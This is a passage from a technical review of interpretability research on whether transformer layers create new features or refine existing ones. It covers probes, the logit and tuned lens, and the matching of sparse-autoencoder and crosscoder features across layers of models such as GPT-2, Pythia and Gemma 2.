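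$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

Li and Subramani found a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection, but close to zero for lexemes at every depth, even where accuracy was nearly perfect. This is probably because a probe that can recognise the form "walked" can learn to label it "walk" as easily as it can learn a random label. Low selectivity therefore means that the probe may be using only the word's identity, not that the layer lacks information about the word. Lexemes also have many more classes than inflections, and rare words account for most of the errors, so the decline in accuracy with depth may partly reflect a harder task.

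*Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a similar objection to control tasks in general. They assume that the activations cannot contain the random labels, but the activations do contain the word, which determines its random label. The paper's own probing method reached 74% on random part-of-speech labels, only 20 points below its score on the real ones, so by this measure it was the least selective method tested. Other tests in the paper pointed the opposite way.

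### From single items to analogies

Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, designed a series of probing tasks, each depending on more parts of a text than the last. He gave short phrases to Llama-3.2-3b, a 28-layer model from Meta, and fitted a classifier at each layer.

| Task | Example | Layers where decoding was best |
|---|---|---|
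| Property of one item | Is "An apple" edible? | 2–7 |
| Relation between two items | Are "church" and "organ" related? | 8–12 |
| Analogy between four items | Is "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" valid? | 10–15 |

This is the order that hierarchical composition predicts, although the ranges for relations and analogies overlap. When Bogdan put about 100 words of filler after the phrase and probed the last filler word, the best layers moved deeper for all three kinds of task. Deep layers were carrying simple facts about the first sentence, so a deeper layer does not necessarily hold more abstract information. Attention may just have copied the information forward.

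In Llama-3.3-70b-Instruct, relations and analogies were easiest to decode in layers 12–16 and 25–33, with a dip between them. The same double peak appeared in Qwen-2.5-72b, which also has 80 layers, but not in DeepSeek-V2.5. The first peak is closer to the small model's peak in layers counted from the bottom, while the second is closer as a share of total depth. Bogdan suggests that the level of abstraction may rise, fall and rise again, or that several hierarchies may run in parallel, since information from buried phrases became easier to decode during the dip. The peaks are clearest in what attention and the MLPs add to the stream, so a simpler possibility is that later layers again write a relation that earlier layers had already found, perhaps in a more exact form.

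### What a probe can read before the model computes it

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes linear decodability as the standard way to formalize the claim that a model has encoded a feature. This standard is too weak for some features. In the worked example, a probe could read "$a$ and $b$" before layer 6 had computed it.

Exclusive-or ("$a$ or $b$, but not both") is a stricter test. The values of any linear score at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have the same sum as its values at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so no threshold can separate the cases where exactly one feature is active from the other two. If a linear probe succeeds, some nonlinear step must already have combined $a$ and $b$.

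The model may not have computed exclusive-or itself. Once layer 6 has written $c$, meaning "$a$ and $b$", the sum $a + b - 2c$ equals 1 when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is active and 0 otherwise. A probe could therefore read exclusive-or from layer 6 onwards even if no neuron computes it and no later layer uses it. Probes on real language models can often read the exclusive-or of two features even when combining them has no evident use.

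In one of Bogdan's relation tasks with this structure, the probe had to predict whether an animal would eat a food, given phrases like "A leaf and a deer". The answer is yes for a plant with a herbivore and for meat with a carnivore, so neither word is enough to determine it. Bogdan trained the probe on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the reverse, after normalising the activations with respect to the food. If the stream had held only a food vector plus an animal vector, the normalisation would have removed the food vector and left the probe at chance accuracy. Accuracy was above chance and peaked at layer 10, so the model had combined the two words by then. The harder analogies have the same structure, because an analogy is valid only if the relation runs in the same direction in both pairs. These two tasks are much better evidence of composition than the single-item task, where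 an early peak could come from information that was already in the word's own vector and only became easier to separate.

When a linear probe fails, the information may also be present in a form the probe can't read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes nonlinear probes that recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones. A layer where linear accuracy jumps may therefore have rearranged information that was already present but harder for a linear probe to read. Under the definition of a new feature used here, that still counts as creation if later layers can now read the feature from one direction.

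### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Probes require the experimenter to choose a property in advance. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, instead applies the model's own output step to an intermediate layer. Because each layer adds to the stream, the final scores for the next token are

$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{j \ge l}(a_j + m_j)\Big)$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix and the sum contains everything the remaining layers add. The logit lens sets that sum to zero:

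$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)$$

On GPT-2 the resulting probabilities approach the final prediction fairly steadily from layer to layer.

The logit lens assumes that intermediate layers already use the directions that the output step expects. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show that this assumption can fail badly. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average prediction at most layers differed from the average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. An abrupt change in logit lens results, such as the one Csordás and colleagues saw midway through Llama models, may therefore mean that the model has begun to form its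 prediction there, or only that the residual stream has begun to use the directions that the output step expects.

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens adds a learned translation for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_lh_l + b_l)$$

The matrix $A_l$ corrects for directions that change between layer $l$ and the output, and the constant $b_l$ stands in for what the later layers add on average. To train them, one runs the model on ordinary text, compares its final probabilities $p$ with the lens's probabilities $q_l$, and adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to reduce

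$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_l) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The target is the model's own output, not the correct next word, so the lens has no incentive to learn facts that the model lacks.

Tuned-lens predictions were more accurate at every depth and tended to improve smoothly from layer to layer. A translation trained for one layer also worked on neighbouring layers, though slightly less well, which suggests that much of the stream changes direction gradually. Belrose and colleagues interpret the results as iterative inference, in which each layer updates a running prediction.

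The smooth curve is weaker support for that view than it appears, because almost any additive stack would produce one, just as it would produce the shrinking errors that Greff and colleagues measured. Averaging can also hide sudden steps. If each token's answer appeared all at once, but at different layers for different tokens, the average would still improve smoothly.

### Guess, then refine

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to follow individual predictions through four models with at most 8 billion parameters. They ranked the vocabulary by how often each token occurs in Wikipedia. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, but only about a third at the last. Around 80% of those early predictions had changed by the last layer. When the first layer's top token was rare,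 it almost always changed. In their account, which they call "guess-then-refine", early layers have little context available and predict common words, which later layers replace with words that fit.

The early guesses probably come from the tuned lens rather than the model. At the same layers, the logit lens ranks rare tokens highest. Gupta and colleagues have good reasons to distrust the logit lens there, but the tuned lens is also biased. If an early layer contained no information about the next token, the most accurate tuned lens would ignore $h_l$ and output the model's average prediction, which ranks common words highest. It would then show "the" even though the model had made no such prediction at that layer.

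Gupta and colleagues tested whether the lens itself caused the common-word predictions. They retrained it so that "the" counted a thousand times less often in the training loss, and "the" remained one of the most frequent predictions in early layers. They also point out that common words dominate only in early layers, though the training procedure is the same for all layers. This doesn't separate the two explanations, since a lens that predicts average word frequencies when it lacks information would also do so mostly in early layers. The retraining is better evidence, but it covers only one word. A more direct test would remove the output direction of "the" from an early layer and check whether this changes what the later layers compute.

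Even if the guesses are real, replacing one with another doesn't necessarily mean that the model refined an existing feature. For the prompt "The capital of Estonia is", the lens might show "the" at layer 3 and "Tallinn" at layer 20. The next-token prediction has improved, and one can call that prediction refinement. But "Tallinn" is not a more exact version of "the". The model had to retrieve a fact about Estonia in between, and the retrieved fact may well be a new feature. The 80% figure doesn't help to decide, because it counts every change of the top token equally, whether two tokens at 31% and 30% swap places or the prediction changes completely. Guess-then-refine therefore describes how the output develops, and is compatible with deeper layers either refining existing features or creating new ones.

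On multiple-choice questions, the lens showed the permitted answers (A, B, C and D) rising to the top of the ranking in the first half of the model, while the choice among them came later. Gupta and colleagues checked this with an experiment that does not depend on the lens. They took the activation at the answer position from a sentiment task, where the answers are "positive" and "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when the swap was made at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was made at a later one. The set of possible answers was evidently fixed at that position by the middle layers. The lens predicted roughly where the change occurred in three of the four models, but not in Llama3-8B.

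They also found that some tokens settle earlier than others. Determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. The lens's default to common words seriously complicates this result, because it makes the lens right early whenever the answer is a common word. The results on facts are harder to explain this way. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. The earlier tokens make the later ones easier to predict, as "New York" does for "City".

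### Why middle layers often give the best representations

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used each layer's activations as text representations for 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. The last layer should have done best if later layers kept adding useful features and preserved the old ones.

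Their explanation is compression. They measured how widely a prompt's token vectors spread by computing

$$S = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the total variation that lies along the $i$-th principal direction. If four directions share the variation equally, $S = \log 4$; if a single direction holds it all, $S = 0$. In Pythia, $S$ dips in the middle layers, and the dip becomes deeper in larger models and as training proceeds. Skean and colleagues propose that the middle layers discard noise but keep what matters, while the last layers specialise in predicting the next token.

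They attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the ones before it. An autoregressive image model also had a dip and performed best in its middle layers, while four image models trained in other ways improved up to their last layers. But compression can't fully explain the advantage of middle layers, because BERT's middle layers also outperform its last layer, even though BERT shows little compression.

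The decline in performance after the middle layers fits the idea that late layers work mainly on the output, but it is poor evidence that they compute nothing new. A late layer might combine several features into one that helps choose the next word but doesn't help sort product reviews. On these tasks, the change would appear only as a drop in performance.

### Checking whether the model uses what a decoder finds

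Because layers add to the residual stream, information can stay decodable long after the model has stopped using it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) measured this in speech models by reconstructing activations from known properties, the reverse of ordinary probing. In the top layers of a model tuned to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds, but those sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction.

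Intervening on the model gives more direct evidence that it uses the information the tuned lens reads. Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most, then for the next most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. They then removed each direction from the model itself, replacing its value with the average. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens closely tracked its influence on the model's final output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The lens was therefore relying largely on directions that matter to the model. However, even directions with almost no effect on the lens had some effect on the model, as one would expect if the residual stream also holds intermediate results that later layers have yet to turn into predictions.

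How well information can be decoded from a layer does not reliably show whether the model uses it there. In image transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that the vectors for the objects affected the answer in middle layers, where a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, the probe read the count accurately, but changing those vectors no longer affected the answer. Relying on the probe alone would therefore place the important computation too late. In language models, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a task when an experimenter adds them to the stream. They can steer the model even where the logit lens does not show the right answer.

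## Matching features between separately analysed layers

To find out whether a layer created a feature, researchers have to check whether the previous layer already had it. They can check thousands of features at once by training a separate SAE on the residual stream at each layer, then searching for a match to each feature in the next layer. Features that have a close match in the next layer are pass-through features, and those with no match in the previous layer may be new.

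The hard part is deciding which features count as a match. Each SAE lists its features in an arbitrary order, so feature 500 at layer 7 may be unrelated to feature 500 at layer 8. Two SAEs can also split similar activations into different features.

### When features fire and where they point

Some measures compare the tokens on which two features are active. Suppose that an earlier feature $U$ is active on 100 tokens of a long text and a later feature $D$ on 40, all of them among the 100. Then

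$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|U\cap D|}{|U\cup D|} = 0.4, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{|U\cap D|}{|U|} = 0.4, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{|U\cap D|}{|D|} = 1$$

Sufficiency is the share of the tokens on which $U$ fires where $D$ also fires, and necessity is the share of the tokens on which $D$ fires where $U$ also fires. If $D$ were a specialised version of $U$, we would expect high necessity and low sufficiency. Pearson correlation also accounts for how strongly the features are active. For rare features that are either on or off, it is approximately the square root of sufficiency times necessity, or 0.63 here.

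Other measures compare decoder directions and don't use text. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Computing it requires only the SAE weights, but two features with the same direction can still fire on different tokens.

The table shows how a few kinds of change would affect the two measures.

| Change from one layer to the next | Activation correlation | Decoder cosine |
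|---|---|---|
| The feature doubles in strength | 1 | 1 |
| The feature drifts to another direction | 1 | Falls |
| The feature keeps its direction but fires on only 40 of its 100 tokens | 0.63 | 1 |
| A neuron combines two features along a fresh direction | Depends on how often the parents occur together | 0 with each parent |

If the threshold for a match is strict, a researcher who compares features by the correlation of their activations will count a feature as persisting when only its direction drifts, and as replaced when its activations sharpen. Using the cosine similarity of the features' directions reverses both classifications.

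Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, add the rule that every feature gets exactly one partner. If the columns of $W^{(A)}$ and $W^{(B)}$ are the decoder directions at two layers, they look for the reordering $P$ that minimises

$$\lVert W^{(A)} - W^{(B)}P \rVert^2$$

along with a similar term for the encoder weights. They first correct for scale. Their dictionaries come from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma models, in which each feature has a threshold below which it stays off. These thresholds grow with the length of the stream vector. Multiplying each decoder direction by its feature's threshold, and dividing the encoder weights by it, leaves the SAE's output unchanged but makes the matching sensitive to scale.

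A language model then compared written descriptions of the paired features. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, it rated almost no pairs before layer 10 as having the same meaning. The share rose after that, and paired features stayed recognisably similar for about five layers. Some of the early mismatch comes from the dictionaries, which differ in how many features they use per token (141 on average at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4). When Balagansky and colleagues chose dictionaries with more similar counts, matched features predicted the next layer's stream better.

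They also used the matching to skip a layer. They encoded the stream at one layer, assigned each feature's activation to its match in the next layer, and decoded with that layer's dictionary. From layer 10 onwards, this reduced accuracy only slightly. But reusing the earlier layer's reconstruction without any matching did at least as well, so the experiment shows that neighbouring streams are similar and is only weak evidence that the matches are right.

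One-to-one matching is also badly suited to detecting new features, because it pairs even a feature that has no predecessor with one left over from the other matches. If one feature splits into three, at least two of the three get the wrong partner.

Tim Lawson and colleagues avoided matching altogether in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), by training a single SAE on the streams of all layers. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. Instead, a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, and the layer varied from token to token. This might mean that features are short-lived, but a shared dictionary gives each feature the same direction at every layer, so drift would also make a feature seem to switch off. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for drift with tuned-lens translations, and the pattern remained. (Crosscoders, another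 kind of joint dictionary, give a feature a separate direction at each layer.)

### High turnover in GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues compared SAE feature activations in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small. Each of the 12 SAEs has 24,576 features and takes as input the residual stream just before a layer, so the layer 0 features describe token embeddings before any layer has changed them. A feature passes through if its correlation with some feature in the next layer is at least 0.95, and disappears if there is no such match. A feature appears if it has no such match in the previous layer. By this standard, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, and about 80% do in the later ones. Other features persist across several layers, such as one for panic that runs from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 at each step.

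To choose the threshold, an experimenter read GPT-3.5's descriptions of pairs of features, judged whether they meant the same thing, and adjusted the threshold accordingly. The descriptions are often wrong. GPT-3.5 described one layer 3 feature as names followed by a country or position, but it fires on "aur", like the layer 4 feature it correlates with at 0.998. Mistakes like this make identical features look different, so they could easily push the threshold too high.

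A correlation threshold of 0.95 is strict. If two features are either on or off, and the later one fires only where the earlier one does, it must fire on about 90% of the earlier feature's tokens to count as the same feature. At 80%, the method would count one feature as disappearing and another as appearing. For example, a layer 8 feature for long number sequences and a layer 9 feature for phone numbers have a correlation of 0.82, below the threshold, although the second looks like a narrower version of the first.

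Necessity and sufficiency give a better idea of where a feature came from. Balcells and colleagues searched for later features with exactly two earlier features scoring 0.999 or above. One layer 2 feature for lamb resembles an AND gate, because it almost never fires unless two layer 1 features both fire, one for sheep and other animals and one for the word "Lamb". A layer 1 feature for "Life" resembles an OR gate. It almost always fires when either of two layer 0 features does, one for organisations with "Life" in their name and one for terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life".

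The resemblance to logic gates is incomplete. High necessity means that the later feature doesn't fire without both parents, but a true AND gate would also fire whenever both are present. High sufficiency doesn't rule out the "Life" feature firing where neither parent does. The gate might also exist only in the SAE, whose encoder could detect a combination that the model hasn't computed, as the thresholded classifier did in the earlier worked example.

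Removing features from the model helps test for causal links between them, but Balcells and colleagues removed only one feature at a time. When two earlier features have an OR-like relationship to a later one, either can keep it active after the other is removed, so removing one at a time can miss a real causal link.

Specialisation can take more than one layer. A layer 5 feature fires on "special" in several contexts, while a related layer 7 feature fires on "Special" in the titles of law enforcement officials. This pair and the earlier "evidence" features are easy to describe as refinement, but a method that matches features by correlation would count the narrower feature as new if its correlation with the broader one were low.

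A feature that seems to disappear may also still be in the stream, in the part that the next layer's SAE fails to reconstruct. To test this, Balcells and colleagues took features that had no next-layer partner with a necessity of at least 0.4. They subtracted the SAE's reconstruction from the next layer's stream and measured how much of the remainder lay along each old feature's direction. They found no sign of the missing features there. This makes it unlikely that the SAE overlooked them, but the test would miss a feature whose direction had changed or one that the next SAE splits among several features.

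### Few new features late in Gemma 2

Laptev and colleagues came to a different view of late layers. They studied Gemma 2 2B using their four-way test, which classifies a feature as inherited, processed, newborn or unexplained. To estimate how common each kind is, they took 250 samples each of web text, children's stories, mathematical text and Python code, and examined every feature active on five tokens from each sample. They treated a feature's nearest match in the previous stream, the MLP output or the attention output as a source if that match was active on the same token.

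Up to about layer 5, many features had no active source. Layers 6 to 15 were fairly stable. From layer 16 onwards, a larger share of active features came only from the previous layer's residual stream. The share that came only from the MLP rose briefly at layer 18 and then fell. Laptev and colleagues conclude that late layers form fewer new features than middle ones.

Intervention experiments suggest that decoder similarity reflects some of the causal structure. At layers 6, 12 and 18, removing a feature's nearest match switched the feature off far more often than removing a random choice from its five nearest matches.

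The researchers' count, however, sets no minimum similarity, so even a distant nearest match can count as a source if it is active. They also counted a feature each time it fired, rather than once per dictionary entry, which gives common inherited features more weight. A late layer could introduce thousands of rare features without changing these shares much.

### How much of the conflict comes from the method

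Measurements in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) help to separate the possible causes. They used the same GPT-2 dictionaries as Balcells and colleagues, and applied one matching rule to both models. A feature has a match if the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and that of some feature in the next layer is at least 0.3, so the two directions can be up to 73 degrees apart.

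| Study | Model | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balcells and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Activation correlation of at least 0.95 | More than half of features unmatched at each layer, about 80% in later ones |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Decoder cosine of at least 0.3 | 86.8% unmatched from layer 0 to 1, 16.0% from 1 to 2, then 30–40% |
| Cho and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Decoder cosine of at least 0.3 | 82.8% unmatched from layer 0 to 1, 51.9% from 1 to 2, then under 5% |
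| Laptev and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Nearest decoder match active on the same token | Fewer active features come from the MLP alone after layer 18 |

In later GPT-2 layers, one matching rule leaves about 80% of features unmatched and the other leaves 30–40%, even though the model and dictionaries are the same. The rules differ in both measure and threshold, so these two choices together account for at least half of the 80% figure. The results don't show how much each contributes, because no row changes only one of them.

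Once past the first two layers, GPT-2 shows considerable turnover by both rules, while late Gemma layers show little by either, so the difference must come from the models or their dictionaries rather than the method. Gemma has more than twice as many layers as GPT-2, so each may have less to change. Different teams also trained the two sets of SAEs in different ways, and a comparison of two models can't rule out that this matters more than the number of layers.

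The figure of under 5% for Gemma's later layers measures loss, because it counts earlier features that have no later match. These layers could still create many new features, since several old features can share one match in the next layer. For instance, if 16,000 features paired up, with each pair sharing one match in the next dictionary, none would be lost, yet half of the next dictionary's 16,000 features might have no predecessor. Laptev and colleagues therefore search backwards, from later features to earlier ones.

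GPT-2's layer 0 dictionary describes the stream before the first attention layer, when each vector depends only on the token and its position. Cho and colleagues reasonably connect the large change at the first step to the arrival of information from other tokens. But Gemma's layer 0 dictionary describes the output of the first layer, after attention has already run once, so the same explanation doesn't fit its 82.8%.

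In GPT-2, some of the 86.8% is probably drift, since the panic feature correlates at 0.97 across this same step. Cho and colleagues also compared the 50 main directions of the two dictionaries as a group, on a scale where identical sets score 1. The score was 0.26, not far above the roughly 0.2 expected from random directions, while later steps scored above 0.9. The first layer evidently changes most of the directions in use, and a feature can keep its activation pattern through that change while failing any test that compares directions.

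The number of features that appear to match across layers can depend heavily on the measure used. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, studied an 18-layer transformer trained on gene activity instead of text. Only 2–3% of its features had a match in the next layer by decoder direction. By co-activation, 97.4–99.8% had a strong link to a feature five or six layers away, meaning that the two fired together at least eight times as often as chance would predict. With thousands of candidates, most features could have at least one such partner, so the second figure doesn't show that they persist.

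### Combinations that similarity misses

All these methods compare features two at a time, but a combination has at least two parents. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, searched for triples instead. Each consists of a feature $s$ in the stream before a layer, a feature $u$ in the layer's MLP output, and a feature $t$ in the stream afterwards. They ranked triples by

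$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[t\mid s,u]-\mathbb{E}[t\mid s]-\mathbb{E}[t\mid u]+\mathbb{E}[t]}{\mathrm{std}(t)}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[t\mid s,u]$ is the average activation of $t$ on tokens where $s$ and $u$ are both active. Suppose $s$ and $u$ occur independently, each on a tenth of tokens. If $t$ is just a copy of $s$, the numerator is $1-1-0.1+0.1=0$. If $t$ means "$s$ and $u$", it is $1-0.1-0.1+0.01=0.81$. A high score therefore picks out targets that depend on both features together.

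Droste and colleagues then removed $u$ from the MLP output on tokens where both $s$ and $u$ were active. They called the effect strong if the average activation of $t$ changed by at least two of its standard deviations. Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open model, the effect was strong for 38,125 of 262,735 candidate triples. In 88.0% of these, the cosines of $t$ with $s$ and with $u$ were both below 0.7, and in 62.1% both were below 0.4.

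A high cosine between $u$ and $t$ was still a fairly reliable sign of a strong effect, but most strong triples did not have one. Of the 3,211 triples with a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% showed a strong effect, and those that did made up only about 6% of all strong triples.

Cosine similarity undercounts features created by combining earlier ones, and it may not identify the sources of the new features it does detect. The reason is partly geometric. If a feature's direction is an equal blend of three perpendicular contributions, its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt3$, or 0.58, so none of them passes a threshold of 0.7. Laptev and colleagues' test would label this feature unexplained instead of newborn, even if the layer had just assembled it. If the MLP writes a conjunction of two features entirely along a new direction, the test would label it newborn, but cosine similarity wouldn't identify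 the two original features, because the new direction is perpendicular to both.

The 88.0% doesn't measure the share of features that layers create by combination, because the researchers selected the triples for interaction and one link from $u$ to $t$ can appear in many triples with different $s$. The main experiment also removes only $u$, so it doesn't show that $t$ needs $s$. In a smaller experiment by Droste and colleagues, removing $s$ strongly affected $u$ in 91.9% of 4,096 highly ranked pairs. This supports the idea that earlier features determine what the MLP writes, but not that each triple is a conjunction.

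The threshold for a strong effect may also be lower than it sounds, because the formula appears to take the standard deviation over all tokens, including the great majority on which the feature is off. If a feature has an activation of 1 on one token in a thousand and 0 elsewhere, its standard deviation is about 0.03. Lowering its activation from 1 to 0.9 would then count as a change of about three standard deviations.

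The result was weaker in a larger model, Gemma 3 4B. Between layers 21 and 22, Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 triples and found 12,139 strong ones. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of the strong triples, and below 0.4 in only 18.9%. Ranking by the cosine between $u$ and $t$ alone would have recovered 68.2% of them. The size of the undercount therefore varies considerably, and the cause could be the model, the layer, the dictionaries or the choice of triples.

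### Two dictionaries for the same layer

SAEs do not find a unique set of features, and two trained on the same layer can differ substantially. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched the features one-to-one and counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

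The two Pythia dictionaries came from the same layer, yet 58% of the features had no close match. If the dictionaries had come from successive layers, the same result would have suggested that those features had vanished. The unmatched features are often meaningful. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but the feature it was paired with in the other SAE has little to do with it. Training more SAEs helps only slowly, and with nine seeds about 35% of features still appeared in just one SAE. A feature's absence from the previous layer's dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked it there.

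SAEs trained from different seeds agree less when they are larger and more when they are trained for longer. SAEs with a ReLU activation and a penalty on total activation are also more stable than those that keep a fixed number of features per token. Earlier studies that trained ReLU SAEs of this kind on GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features recurred. The GPT-2 dictionaries that Balcells and colleagues used also have ReLU activations, so seeds probably account for less of their turnover than the Pythia result suggests.

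With Gemma, the bias may go the other way. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, and they argue that the matches found by Balagansky and colleagues probably depend on this. Laptev and colleagues and Cho and colleagues also used Gemma Scope, so the low turnover they found in late Gemma layers may have the same cause. The shared seed does not simply keep each feature at the same index, because Balagansky and colleagues got a high error when they paired features by index. But it could still lead two SAEs to divide similar activations in similar ways.

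Closely matched features from different dictionaries may still affect the model differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from an image model, then separately removed the matching feature found by an SAE trained with another seed. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, the second removal nearly reproduced the effect of the first for 12% to 70% of pairs. In the setting with the lowest share, 208 of 512 pairs did not meet this standard even though their encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7.

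Li compares what two features contribute to the layer with a formula that combines direction and activation:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

This is the squared difference between their contributions, relative to the size of the first. Here $c$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine of the activations across tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. With identical directions, equal strengths and $\rho = 0.8$, the error is 0.4, above Li's limit of 0.25. A rule based on this error mispredicted the outcome for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the two cosines. Li tested the error-based rule on dictionaries for a single layer of an image model, so its accuracy between layers of a language model is unknown.

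An SAE's features depend on its training recipe as well as its seed. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, two SAEs each have a feature for the "al" in "et al." Cho and colleagues report that removing one feature lowers the model's score for that token by 0.38, while removing the other lowers it by 2.72.

To estimate turnover better, researchers could therefore train several SAEs on each layer, measure how many features go unmatched between SAEs of the same layer, and count only the excess between layers as evidence of change. The GPT-2 figures allow a rough version of this comparison. From layer 1 to layer 2, only 16.0% of features lacked a match by cosine similarity, and that includes any disagreement between the dictionaries. Unless the layer 0 dictionary is far less stable than its neighbours, most of the 86.8% unmatched from layer 0 to layer 1 must come from the model rather than the dictionaries.

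## Learning one set of features for many layers

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on several layers at once. For each token, a feature has a single activation that applies to all the layers, so researchers don't have to match features from separate SAEs afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in October 2024 in a research note they described as preliminary.

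To find the activations $f$, a crosscoder adds up a contribution from each layer's residual stream $h_l$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W^{l}_{enc}\,h_l + b_{enc}\Big)$$

It then rebuilds each layer with a separate decoder:

$$\hat h_l = W^{l}_{dec}\,f + b^{l}_{dec}$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

$$\sum_l \lVert h_l-\hat h_l\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\sum_l \lVert W^{l}_{dec,i}\rVert$$

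Here $W^l_{dec,i}$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ at layer $l$. Its length measures how much the feature contributes to that layer's reconstruction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A feature whose decoder vectors have length 1 in each of nine layers adds nine times its activation to the penalty, as much as nine separate SAE features would. If the penalty instead used the length of the nine vectors concatenated into one, the feature would add $\sqrt9 = 3$ times its activation. Cross-layer transcoders, a related tool, use this smaller penalty.

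A crosscoder treats features at different layers as the same if they are active on the same inputs, even if their directions differ. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with a 2021 method by Yun and colleagues, which fits a single dictionary to all layers and treats features as the same if they have the same direction. A feature whose direction changes across layers is therefore one feature in a crosscoder but several in Yun's dictionary.

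Defining features by activation can also make a composed feature seem to exist before the model computes it. In the worked example from the start of the report, layer 6 computes $c$, meaning "$a$ and $b$". Whenever $c$ is active, the stream before layer 6 already contains $u_a+u_b$. A crosscoder could therefore use one feature with the direction $u_a+u_b$ in earlier layers and $u_a+u_b+u_c$ in later ones. If the three directions are perpendicular and have length 1, this feature adds $\sqrt2$, or about 1.4, to the sparsity penalty at each early layer, while separate features for $a$ and $b$ add 2. The crosscoder would then show a single feature that turns by about 35 degrees at layer 6, although the layer had computed a conjunction. Whether training finds this solution depends on how often $a$ and $b$ occur together.

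### Peaks and drift in an 18-layer model

Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and, for comparison, a separate SAE at each layer. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, though at large compute budgets it needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach a given loss. The lower loss means that much of what the stream contains at one layer recurs at others, up to a linear change.

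In a random sample of 50 features, most had a decoder vector that was longest at one layer and shorter on either side. The length sometimes dropped abruptly but often changed gradually, and many features contributed substantially at most or all layers. Features also don't seem to span a typical number of layers. When the researchers restricted each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss improved fairly steadily as the window grew, with no width at which the benefit levelled off.

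A feature that fades may still be there unchanged, because the researchers first rescaled the activations so that every layer counted about equally. In many models the residual stream grows roughly exponentially with depth, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports the same growth in an 18-layer Anthropic model. If the stream doubles in length after a feature appears and no layer changes the feature, the feature's rescaled length halves. If a feature instead stays strong for many layers, some of those layers are probably strengthening it.

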